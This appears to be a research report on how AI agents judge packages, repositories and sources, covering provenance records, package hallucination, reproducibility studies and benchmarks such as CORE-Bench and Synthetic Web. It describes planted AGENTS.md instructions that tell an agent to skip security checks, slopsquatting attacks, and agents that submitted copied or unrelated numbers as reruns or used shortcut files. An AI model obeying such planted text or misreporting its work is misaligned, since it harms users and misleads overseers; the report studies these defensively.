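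The researchers then sorted badges into three types. An assessment badge shows the result of an analysis by an outside service, such as whether the tests pass or the dependencies are up to date. A lookup badge repeats a public number, such as downloads. A static badge only displays a fixed statement, such as "PRs welcome".

The researchers tested each supposed signal by comparing packages with and without the badge, checking whether the badge added information beyond stars, downloads and other visible figures, and tracking packages for nine months before and after their first badge.

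Badges for quality assurance, most of which show build status or test coverage, were good evidence that a package had tests. The researchers found test files in 60.7% of all packages and in 93.5% of those with such a badge. Seeing the badge therefore raises the odds that a package has tests from 1.5 to 14.4, a likelihood ratio of about 9. But the agent can check the repository for test files directly. Among packages with tests, those with the badge had test suites only 18% larger, after the researchers controlled for other factors.

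Dependency badges were weaker evidence. Packages with them had 27% higher odds of having all their dependencies up to date, which would move the probability from 37% to about 43%. Badges that only gave information, such as the licence, raised the odds by 17%. Trockman and colleagues suggest that maintainers add badges while tidying a project, which would explain why even static badges coincide with some improvement. The improvement lasted longer when the badge came from a dependency checker.

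Projects with a support badge took 30% longer to close issues than projects without one, the opposite of what one would expect. Most of these badges link to a chat room, so some of the support may have moved there.

The data come from 2017, and the researchers recorded only whether a badge was present, not what it showed. An agent shouldn't rely on the image either, because the README's author chooses both the image and the page it links to. A "passing" badge could be a fixed picture or belong to another project. The agent should open the service's own page and check that it covers this repository and a recent version.

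### Packages that borrow a repository

A package can appear to have another project's stars because its publisher supplies the repository link on its registry page. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) calls this URL confusion when the package is malicious. Websites that rate packages may also credit the package with the other project's contributors and README.

The researchers tested this on SourceRank, which adds up 18 measures of a package's popularity and quality. A link to another project's repository can raise five of them. Among 210 malicious packages uploaded to PyPI in late 2024, 15 used such a link. Those 15 had an average score of 10, compared with 7.75 for benign packages. One linked to the repository of httpx, which has more than 14,000 stars. The share of malicious packages using the trick was 7.0%, up from 4.2% in an older collection, but several of the 15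 came from the same campaign, so the increase may be chance.

Wrong links can also be honest mistakes, and many packages have no link. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found no valid repository address for 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. An agent should therefore look for the package's exact name in the repository's installation instructions and build files. It can also compare the package's files with the repository's.

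### How a signed record ties a package to its source

A provenance record is stronger evidence, because its author can't simply type in another project's address. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm introduced these records in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, describes how the system works:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a script that a service such as GitHub runs to build and release software.
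2. When the workflow runs, the service gives it a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. Sigstore, a public signing service, accepts the token and issues a short-lived certificate. The certificate names the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag.
4. The workflow uses the certificate to sign a record that links a digital fingerprint of the package to the workflow that produced it.
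5. The registry publishes the record beside the package. Anyone can check that the signature is valid, the fingerprint matches the downloaded file, and the certificate names the expected repository.

Estimates of how common such records are depend on which packages researchers count. Solarin and colleagues found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across four registries had them for their latest release. Among npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024, Santos-Grueiro found records for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. A missing record is therefore weak evidence against an obscure package, but a package that used to have records and now lacks one deserves a closer look.

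In March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package. Unlike earlier releases, these had not come through a trusted workflow. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro applied this rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents, and it flagged 17, all from packages that had previously carried such evidence. It also blocked semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

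The rule checks only whether evidence is present. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it, in most cases by adding provenance from a repository of their own. An agent must therefore check which repository is listed in the provenance record. It can also refuse any release less than a day old, which would have kept out 36 of the 41.

A valid provenance record shows where a package came from, but the code at that source may still be wrong or malicious. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious package versions that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted workflows.

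A provenance record doesn't guarantee that someone else can rebuild the package. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and compare the results with the published files, ignoring differences that don't affect the code. Among packages without provenance, they rebuilt and matched about 27% on npm and 32% on PyPI. They succeeded much more often with packages that had provenance, but the records themselves added at most 3.6 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from how those projects build and release software.

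A failed match is weak evidence of tampering because harmless causes are common. The most frequent was a different version of a build tool or dependency, which is again a pinning problem. For example, one package's author generated C code with Cython 3.2.3, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different files.

### OpenSSF Scorecard

An agent could also use a tool that inspects the repository. The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard runs up to 18 automated checks, such as whether someone reviews code changes and whether the project has known vulnerabilities. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains that each check gives a score from 0 to 10, with a weight of 10, 7.5, 5 or 2.5 depending on the risk. The overall score is a weighted average that leaves out inconclusive checks:

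$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose Scorecard can evaluate only four checks for the duplicate-records program. It has a licence (weight 2.5, score 10) and no known vulnerabilities (weight 7.5, score 10), but no code review (weight 7.5, score 0) and no recent activity (weight 7.5, score 0). Its overall score is the weighted average, 100/25, or 4.0.

The 2022 study found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, found the opposite in a much larger sample of 146,951 npm repositories. They blame the earlier result on a small sample and incomplete vulnerability data. Another possible reason is that well-run projects attract people who look for and report vulnerabilities.

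The newer result is partly circular because one of the checks in the overall score counts open vulnerabilities, the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. If the duplicate-records program had ten known vulnerabilities, its score would fall from 4.0 to 1.0 with no change in its security practices.

The association was also modest. When Zahan and Williams matched repositories by size, age, popularity and other features, those with above-average scores had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, compared with a mean of 16.4 across all repositories. The higher-scoring repositories also took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. Looking at single checks avoids the overlap. Active maintenance and pinned dependencies were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but code review was associated with more.

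Research code tends to score low on the OpenSSF Scorecard. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median of 2.9 for 5,937 research repositories, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organization. The Scorecard's check for active maintenance gives its top score to projects with weekly changes over the past 90 days, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026). That paper cites earlier work in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored zero on this check. A program that its author finished along with a paper would also score zero, even if it still works.

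The individual checks are more useful to an agent than the overall score. The agent can find known vulnerabilities by searching a public database such as OSV for the exact version it plans to install.

### Packages that don't exist

Sometimes an agent tries to install a package that the model made up. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models and found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models didn't exist. The models produced 205,474 different made-up names in all. An attacker can publish a package under one of these names and wait for someone to install it. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the term "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025.

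For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts in April 2026 to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others, but much smaller open models still do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of its package names.

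All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering one of them. Attackers don't seem to have done this often. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

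The models answered from memory, but an agent with internet access can look up each name in the live registry before installing anything. If the registry has no such package, the agent should go back to the project's documentation to find the correct name rather than install the nearest match.

A name that exists in a package registry may still belong to the wrong package. Raj and Sahu (2026) report in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the invented names they flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil". Code that uses the popular Pillow package imports it under the name PIL, so an agent that installs the name it sees in the import will get the wrong package. The agent should also check when the package first appeared, whether the project's own instructions use that exact name, and whether OSV lists it as malicious.

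### Files addressed to agents

Some repositories now contain files with instructions for AI agents. AGENTS.md is an open format for these instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads an equivalent file, CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026. It found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. These files are probably rarer in less popular repositories, which hold much of the research code.

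The typical set of instructions has about 800 words, and 98% of sets contain at least one rule. Most rules cover ordinary matters such as code style, build commands and testing, but 74% of the directives give no reason. About a third of the sets show signs of automatic generation, use of a tool, text shared with other projects, or an AI-assisted first version. A long, tidy AGENTS.md is therefore not good evidence of a careful maintainer.

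An agent should treat repository files and package metadata as information about the project. Its task comes from the user, and a stranger gains no authority over that task by publishing a repository. The agent has good reason to follow an AGENTS.md file if the user's own team wrote it for the project the agent is working on. It doesn't have that reason if it found the repository through a search, because the user may never have heard of the person who wrote the file.

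Suppose the AGENTS.md in the duplicate-records repository contains the command that runs the tests, an instruction to skip security checks during installation, and an instruction to recommend this program over its competitors. The agent can use the test command if it has read what the command does and running it serves the user's request. It should ignore the instruction to skip security checks and tell the user about it. The instruction to recommend the program is no evidence that the program is better, and is a reason to examine the author's other claims more closely. The agent should treat text in a README, a code comment or an issue thread the same way.

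This is harder if the agent's software loads instruction files automatically, because a stranger's text may then reach the model in the same form as the user's own rules. Designers can turn off automatic loading for downloaded repositories and pass the files to the model as quoted material. Zarzycki took a similar precaution in the census, telling the models that analyzed the files to treat them all as data.

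## Rerunning published code and data

An agent has to run a repository's code to find out whether it gives the results the authors reported. SCORE measured how often published results pass this kind of check. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and emailed the authors when they found nothing online. According to the Center for Open Science, they obtained data for 24% of the papers.

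Analysts then tried to reproduce claims from 143 papers, including some whose data they had to rebuild from public sources such as census records. They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 54% of the papers and at least roughly for 74%. A rough match meant that effects were within 15% of the published values and p-values within 0.05. The rates depended heavily on the materials available to the analysts.

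| What analysts had | At least a rough match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| The authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| Public sources, from which they rebuilt the data | 38% | 11% |

The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript, whose counts differ slightly from the final ones. The manuscript also reports that, of the papers with both data and code, 63% reproduced with little more effort than pressing a button, while the rest needed repairs or didn't reproduce.

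### Why papers with shared code do better

Authors who expect others to look at their code may check it more carefully. Careful authors may also be more willing to share their code. Or sharing may simply let analysts follow the original steps instead of guessing them from the text.

Guesswork could explain much of the pattern in the table. When analysts had to write their own code, exact matches fell by 34 points but rough matches fell by only 18, which we would expect if the analysts mostly got small details wrong.

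Journals that require sharing partly test whether shared code and data are only a sign of careful authors, because careless authors have to share too. In journals that required authors to share data, 71% of the tested papers reproduced exactly, compared with 40% in journals with no such rules. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced more than 85% of the claims in 110 articles from journals that required both data and code. So high reproduction rates don't seem to depend on authors choosing to share. But most journals with these rules were in economics and political science, and the rules also make checking easier, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing made the papers more accurate.

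A cleaner test would hide the code from the analysts, then compare papers with and without public code. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. Their analysts were language models that never saw the original code, and the models matched the published results about as often whether or not the code was public. This suggests that shared code mainly makes a paper easier to check, though the models matched so few effect sizes exactly that the test could have missed a moderate difference.

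An agent should therefore give little credit for an archive of data and code that it hasn't opened. It also shouldn't assume that a paper without an archive is wrong, since nobody knows whether that paper's results would reproduce. A promise to provide data on request is worth almost nothing. *Evaluating the reproducibility and verifiability of nutrition research* cites a study that requested the data behind nearly 1,800 papers containing such a promise and received it in 6.8% of cases.

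### Language models as analysts

Holtdirk and colleagues used 180 published studies from SCORE, with one claim from each. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, the paper and the data, and told it not to copy statistics from the paper. In a fresh, isolated environment, the model chose one reasonable analysis, wrote and ran the code, and reported a test statistic and a conclusion. They did this five times per study, then averaged the effect sizes and took the majority conclusion.

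They compared effects using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Eleven studies produced no usable effect size. In the other 169, the model reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its effect size was within 0.05 of the original in only 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%. Part of the gap arises because the model analyzed data from a later replication when the original data weren't available, and replications tend to find weaker effects.

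Human analysts had already studied 82 of these datasets. On this subset, the model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of studies and the humans in 83%. The higher rate doesn't make the model the better analyst. Every claim asserted an effect in a particular direction, so an analyst who always answered "same conclusion" would score 100%. We can't tell from this study how often the model agrees with false claims, so we don't know how informative its agreement is. The human analysts were also freer to choose their approach. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but only 0.11 with the humans'.

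The model may not have made much use of the paper. Removing the methods section left the share of close matches at 24%, and providing only the abstract lowered it to 22%. The researchers suggest that the model based its analysis mainly on the claim and the structure of the data. To check what the authors did, an agent should therefore list the choices in the methods section and confirm that its code follows each one.

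Some errors were easy to spot. In 20 of 6,300 runs across all models and conditions, the effect came out larger than 10 standard deviations. Nine of those runs used a rank-based test on five observations and reported its statistic, 15, as a z-score, which implied an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. A plausible result from the wrong variable or subsample would be much harder to catch, and even experts can struggle to tell such an error from a legitimate difference in method.

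The researchers capped each run at $5 or 100 messages, so the five runs cost at most $25 per study. Human re-analysis of 100 studies had taken 507 analysts several years. At $25 or less per study, an agent could re-analyze any study that an important decision depends on, and look closer if it reaches a different conclusion.

Agents do much better when they have the original code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 221 tasks based on the data and code of 54 papers. They had first run the code themselves to confirm that it gave stable results. Claude Code completed 93% of the tasks correctly, and OpenAI's Codex completed 62%.

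Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex ten tasks in which the right answer was that missing data or code made a rerun impossible. Both agents always recognized this when they had only the repository. When they also had the paper, Claude Code recognized it 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead. The researchers then added an instruction to look for analyses that came close to the published results. Codex fell to 60%, but Claude Code scored 70%, so Claude Code's errors came from seeing the paper rather than from the instruction. Designers can avoid the problem by hiding the reported result until the rerun is over.

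### Rerunning machine-learning code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can rerun existing code. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README. It has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the output. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the top agent in 2024 got 21% of these hardest tasks right. A late-2025 model reached 78%, and the team that runs CORE-Bench then considered it solved.

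In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then examined how agents had reached their answers. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and shortcuts in 20 tasks, such as an old output file that already contained the answer. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% using software built for the benchmark, and several other agents missed only one task.

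The software around the model greatly affected the score. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex but 51% in the software Claude had used. In one failure with that software, GPT-5.4 found an empty data folder, searched the web for the paper's results, and submitted a number from a different experiment. A user who saw only the final answer might have taken it for a successful rerun.

The agents' confidence didn't help identify such cases. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how likely they were to have succeeded, the average answer was 32%, though they had succeeded 93% of the time. Confidence fell as failed commands piled up, but failed commands were unrelated to the final outcome. A log of what the agent ran is therefore more useful than its estimate. The log also shows how the agent dealt with errors. Fixing a specific fault led to a correct answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewriting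 the code from scratch. A rewrite is also a weaker check, because it tests a different program from the published one.

In PaperBench, a much more demanding test, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to write their own code for 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and run the experiments. Its 8,316 grading items give credit for partial progress. The best agent in 2025 scored 21%, compared with 41% for people with machine-learning PhDs who had 48 hours. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 29% for GPT-5.5 and 34% for their own system, which divides the work among several agents.

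In October 2026, *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten agents, with an average score of 59%, but it fully reproduced (scored above 90% on) only 13 papers. No agent fully reproduced any of 71 others. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73% for setting up the experiments, 69% for running them and 53% for validation, which meant showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On one task, its simulation of an optical component earned full marks for running but only 42% for validation.

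As of late 2026, agents can nearly always rerun code that works, but they seldom fully rebuild an experiment from its description. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper. The researchers had confirmed that all 93 experiments could run, yet the best agent fell short on 86% of them. Even if agents always failed to rebuild unsound papers' experiments, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.86, lowering the probability that a paper is sound from 49% to 45%.

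### A perfect rerun of a wrong number

A successful rerun shows that the published number comes from the published code and data. Miske and colleagues point out that the finding can still be wrong because of an invalid analysis, errors in the data, or p-hacking. In machine learning, another common cause is information from the test data leaking into training.

Suppose the paper on the duplicate-records program reports 97.6% accuracy at deciding whether two records belong to the same patient. The published script shuffles 10,000 pairs of records, trains the program on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. But many patients appear in several pairs, so most of the test pairs include a patient who also appears in the training pairs.

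| Test pairs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a patient from the training data | 1,800 | 1,782 | 99% |
| With only new patients | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,952 | 97.6% |

An agent that runs the script with the same random seed, which fixes the shuffle, will get exactly 97.6%. But a hospital will use the program on new patients, and there it is right only about 85% of the time. An older program that scores 92% on new patients would be the better choice, but the rerun would lead the agent to favor the new one.

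Rerunning the script more carefully wouldn't reveal the leak, because the leak is in the script itself. Code with a leak is as likely to reproduce the published result as code without one, so an exact match is almost no evidence about whether there is a leak. To find it, the agent has to read how the script divides the data and count the patients who appear in both the training and test sets. It should then divide the data by patient, retrain the program and test it again.

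### How much results change with the analysis

Even a script with no mistakes carries out only one of several reasonable analyses. For SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026), at least five people independently re-analyzed the data behind one claim from each of 100 papers. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the re-analyses came within 0.05 of the original effect in Cohen's d, and 57% came within 0.20. The analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no clear effect 24%, and found the opposite effect 2%.

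If a paper reports an effect of 0.30, rerunning its code should give 0.30 every time. But by these averages, only about a third of independent analysts would get between 0.25 and 0.35, and more than four in ten would get below 0.10 or above 0.50. An agent that has only rerun the code can say the number is reported correctly, but it should be much more cautious about the effect's size than its direction.

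The agent can run a small robustness test by changing one or two of the authors' choices. It should pick the alternatives before seeing their results and report all of them. Otherwise, it may keep trying alternatives until one agrees with the paper. The test uses the original data, so it can't show whether the finding would hold in new data, as about half of those tested in SCORE did.

### How much checking to do

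A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

$$c < p \times q \times L$$

Here *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the probability that the source has a serious fault, *q* is the probability that the check finds the fault, and *L* is the loss if nobody finds it.

In an invented example, a program has a 25% chance of a serious fault, and a $1 test finds 60% of such faults. The test is worth running if a missed fault would cost more than about $7. If the program passes, the chance of a fault falls to 12%. A $25 check that finds half of the remaining faults is then worthwhile only if a missed one would cost more than about $425. The $25 check would be excessive for a user who wants a list of programs to look through, but cheap for a hospital that might merge two people's medication records.

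The real costs vary about as widely. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), attempts to rerun the code of 45 papers cost about $4 with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and $120 with OpenAI's o3, or roughly 9 cents and $2.70 a paper. Chen and colleagues spent about $33 a paper to have GPT-5.5 rebuild experiments from scratch. An agent should therefore start with the cheapest check and continue only if the answer matters enough:

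1. Run a short test. The agent copies the repository into an isolated environment that contains none of the user's files or passwords, installs the dependencies there, turns off network access, and runs the program on a small sample with a time limit.
2. Reproduce one key result. The agent deletes any saved outputs, reruns the number that its answer depends on, and only then compares it with the paper. It also reads the code that produces that number, looking for leaks and other mistakes.
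3. Rerun everything. The agent reproduces the remaining main results and tries other reasonable analyses.

*PaperBenchX* uses a safeguard that would suit the second and third steps. After an agent finishes, the evaluators copy only its code into a fresh environment, run it with the network off, and score only the results of that run. The agent therefore gets no credit for a number it copied from the web or an old output file.

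A test may fail because of a missing package or a changed file path, so the agent should try to fix the specific fault within a time limit. If it runs out of time, it should tell the user that it couldn't run the code, not that the result is wrong. If the code runs, the agent should say exactly what it ran, since running an example on ten records is much weaker evidence than reproducing the paper's main result.

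Sometimes a different test is better than a full rerun. For the duplicate-records request, the hospital could label 200 pairs of its own records by hand, and the agent could run the program on them in the isolated environment. The accuracy estimate would be rough, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points if the true accuracy is 85%. But it would be based on the kind of records the program will have to handle, and a leak in the authors' test couldn't inflate it.

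## Artificial webs and source ratings: testing an agent's judgment

To test whether an agent judges sources well, researchers need to know which sources are right, and on the open web they often don't. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 write four small internets full of fictional companies, laws and court cases, so the researchers knew which claims were true and models couldn't answer from memory.

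### How the artificial webs work

The four worlds contain 77 websites and 15,476 articles. For each world, the generator picks topics and creates profiles for news sites, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites. Each profile includes a political bias, a writing style and a credibility score that the agents never see. About 43% of sites get a low score, between 0.1 and 0.4, and the rest get a high one, between 0.6 and 0.9. Shah and Ozgur left out scores in between because models in pilot tests struggled to judge those sites. This makes the test cleaner but less like the real web. How often a site publishes doesn't depend on its score, so agents can't use publishing frequency to judge credibility.

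For each topic, GPT-5 writes a timeline of facts, articles that describe those facts from different viewpoints, and false claims with invented studies, numbers and quotations. It also writes questions with exact answers. The researchers asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped those it answered correctly at least twice, leaving 587 questions.

An agent can open any article or run a search, which returns ten results, each with a title, snippet and web domain. After at most 100 rounds, it must give a short answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and an explanation. The prompt includes a warning that some sources are unreliable and an instruction to compare several. Each agent answers every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with a false article at the top of its first search results. This article contradicts the correct answer, but all the accurate articles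 are still available.

### One question and its false article

One question is about the maximum penalty, under a fictional law, for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles on different sites give the correct answer, $2.5 million per violation. The false article has a headline that begins "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know." It gives $8.7 million and cites a "Whitfield–Sato Compliance Review" that no other article mentions. It also claims that the $2.5 million figure comes from an early draft of the law.

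GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure. The story about an early draft may have contributed, because it gives an agent a reason to dismiss every article that disagrees. Searching for the compliance review would have shown that no other source mentioned it.

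### What one false article did to accuracy

| Who answered | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The false article reduced the number of correct answers from the top four models by between 65% and 86%. The two smallest models failed almost every question even without it, so their results don't measure how they judge sources.

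The human scores come from 50 questions in one world, and Shah and Ozgur present them only as evidence that the questions are answerable. The reported 93% isn't possible with one answer per question, because 46 correct answers would be 92% and 47 would be 94%. Either some questions had more than one answer or the figure is wrong. People also seem to have answered each question under both conditions, so someone who had already found the right answer could have remembered it when the false article appeared.

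The experiment doesn't show why the models failed, because the false article ranked first and was also written to discredit the correct answer. Moving the article to tenth place would separate the two effects. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high rank as strong evidence, but they haven't tested this. Their grader recorded whether each wrong answer repeated the planted claim, but they published only accuracy.

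All six models are from OpenAI and date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do much better. Shah and Ozgur haven't released all the articles, because people could use their method to mass-produce misinformation, so other researchers can't easily test current agents in the same worlds.

### Searching and confidence

The false article hardly changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without it and 6.61 with it. When the false article was present, GPT-5 made at least five calls on 62% of questions and o3 did so on 42%.

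These averages don't show whether the agents ignored conflicts or never saw them. An agent that reads only the false article has no reason to keep searching. A better measure would be how often agents search again after opening two articles that disagree. More searching doesn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-5 made 162 calls to build one timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

The agents' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell, and their Brier scores, which measure the error in their stated probabilities, got worse. If an agent were as accurate as GPT-5 but always reported 90% confidence, its Brier score would rise from 0.29 without the false article to 0.66 with it. A user who relied on the stated confidence would not know that the answers had become much less reliable.

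### Scoring real web pages

Invented websites have no reputation, so an artificial web can't show how an agent treats a famous journal or a government agency. Test designers can study this on the real web, but they have to decide what counts as a good source.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 web pages that 12 AI and search systems cited or returned for 100 questions. The questions came from existing collections and covered shopping, fact-checking, debates, multi-step research and forum posts. A language model gave each page 1 to 5 points on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, author accountability, ownership transparency, domain authority and layout. Relevance, accuracy and objectivity each count 1.5 times as much as each of the other measures, but those other five, which concern a page's age, appearance and origin, still make up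 53% of the maximum score.

Some of the rules directly reward a source's standing. Any .gov or .edu address gets full marks for domain authority, and a page that doesn't say who owns it loses points. To get full marks for accuracy, a page should cite primary sources, such as government or scientific ones. The grading model judges a page from its own text, so a fabricated page with good references could score highly unless the model happened to detect the fabrication.

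Suppose a university press release repeats the claim that the duplicate-records program is 97.6% accurate. An anonymous blogger shows that the figure is inflated because the same patients appear in both the training and test data. The scores below are invented but follow SourceBench's rules.

| Measure | Press release | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | 4 | 5 |
| Objectivity | 4 | 4 |
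| Freshness | 5 | 5 |
| Author accountability | 4 | 2 |
| Ownership transparency | 5 | 2 |
| Domain authority | 5 | 3 |
| Layout | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted total out of 100 | 88 | 80 |

The press release scores eight points higher than the blog post, although the blog post is right. Jin and colleagues designed the score around what users value in a page, and users may reasonably want to know who wrote it. But a developer who used this score to choose a research agent would tend to pick one that relies on authority cues.

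GPT-5 came first with 89 points and Grok-4.1-Fast second with 83. Gensee, a search tool whose maker is listed as an affiliation by one of the researchers, came third, and Google Search came seventh with 80. Jin and colleagues write that the grader stayed within half a point of human scores on every measure, but their figures show an average error of 0.91 points for freshness. They also conclude that better sources lead to better answers. Across the nine systems they tested on multi-step questions, source scores correlate with correct answers at 0.77, but the correlation drops to 0.30 without GPT-5.

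### Rating whole websites

An easier approach is to look up each website in a published list of credibility ratings. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 web domains. They asked four assistants about 100 claims on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, then calculated what share of the citations to rated domains went to credible ones. SourceBench also includes versions of three of these assistants, and the two tests rank them in opposite orders.

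| Assistant | SourceBench score | Citations to credible domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.2% |
| Perplexity | 78.5 | 86.3% |

The tests used different questions and product versions, so both results may be right. How long GPT-5 reasoned may also matter. In the domain study, it thought at length in 58 of 600 conversations, and 85.8% of its citations in those went to credible domains, compared with 69.8% in the rest. But GPT-5 chose when to think at length, so the questions may have differed too. A claim that one assistant "cites better sources" therefore means little without a definition of "better".

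Domain ratings are even less useful for judging papers and code. Vykopal and colleagues treat all research publications as credible, so a paper gets the same rating before and after its retraction. A rating for GitHub would apply equally to working programs and malware on the site.

*DR. BENCH* (2025), a test with 214 report-writing tasks, comes closer to rewarding authority outright. For each task, experts list links to official or primary sources with the necessary information, excluding blogs and forums. An agent can get credit for citing a listed website even if it cites a different page, but it gets no such credit for finding the blog post that exposes the leak.

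Experts can instead judge the individual pages that an agent cites. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five experts reviewed answers from an Icelandic service about the European Union. They flagged at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency and fit to the question didn't predict whether its sources were trustworthy. Giving the model a list of trusted domains raised those domains' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. This kind of review can catch a bad page on a respected website, but it measures expert opinion, not whether the claims turned out to be true.

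### Accurate citations of false claims

Many tests of research agents check only whether a cited page supports the agent's claim. An agent that wrote "a randomized trial found that blue light worsens bixonimania" and cited the fake preprint would pass such a test. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy".

The researchers demonstrated this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a plausible false one, both with supporting citations. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the citation score from an existing benchmark stayed flat. A separate score, based on checking each claim against other evidence from the web, fell steadily.

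Scores for the two qualities also diverged when Ben Avraham and colleagues tested three open-source research agents on real questions. Each score runs from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Citation score | Factual accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.8 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 |

The agent with the best citations wrote the least accurate reports. Three agents built on different models are too few to establish a general pattern, but this result shows that citation quality and report accuracy have to be scored separately.

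Checking claims against the web has limits too. In May 2024, a search for other evidence about bixonimania would have found mostly the hoax itself. DREAM also scores the reputation of the cited domains, so part of it rewards authority.

### How often models guess

Tests of factual knowledge show why an agent needs to be able to say that it doesn't know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports a rate of 60% for GPT-6 Sol and 54% for its replacement in September.

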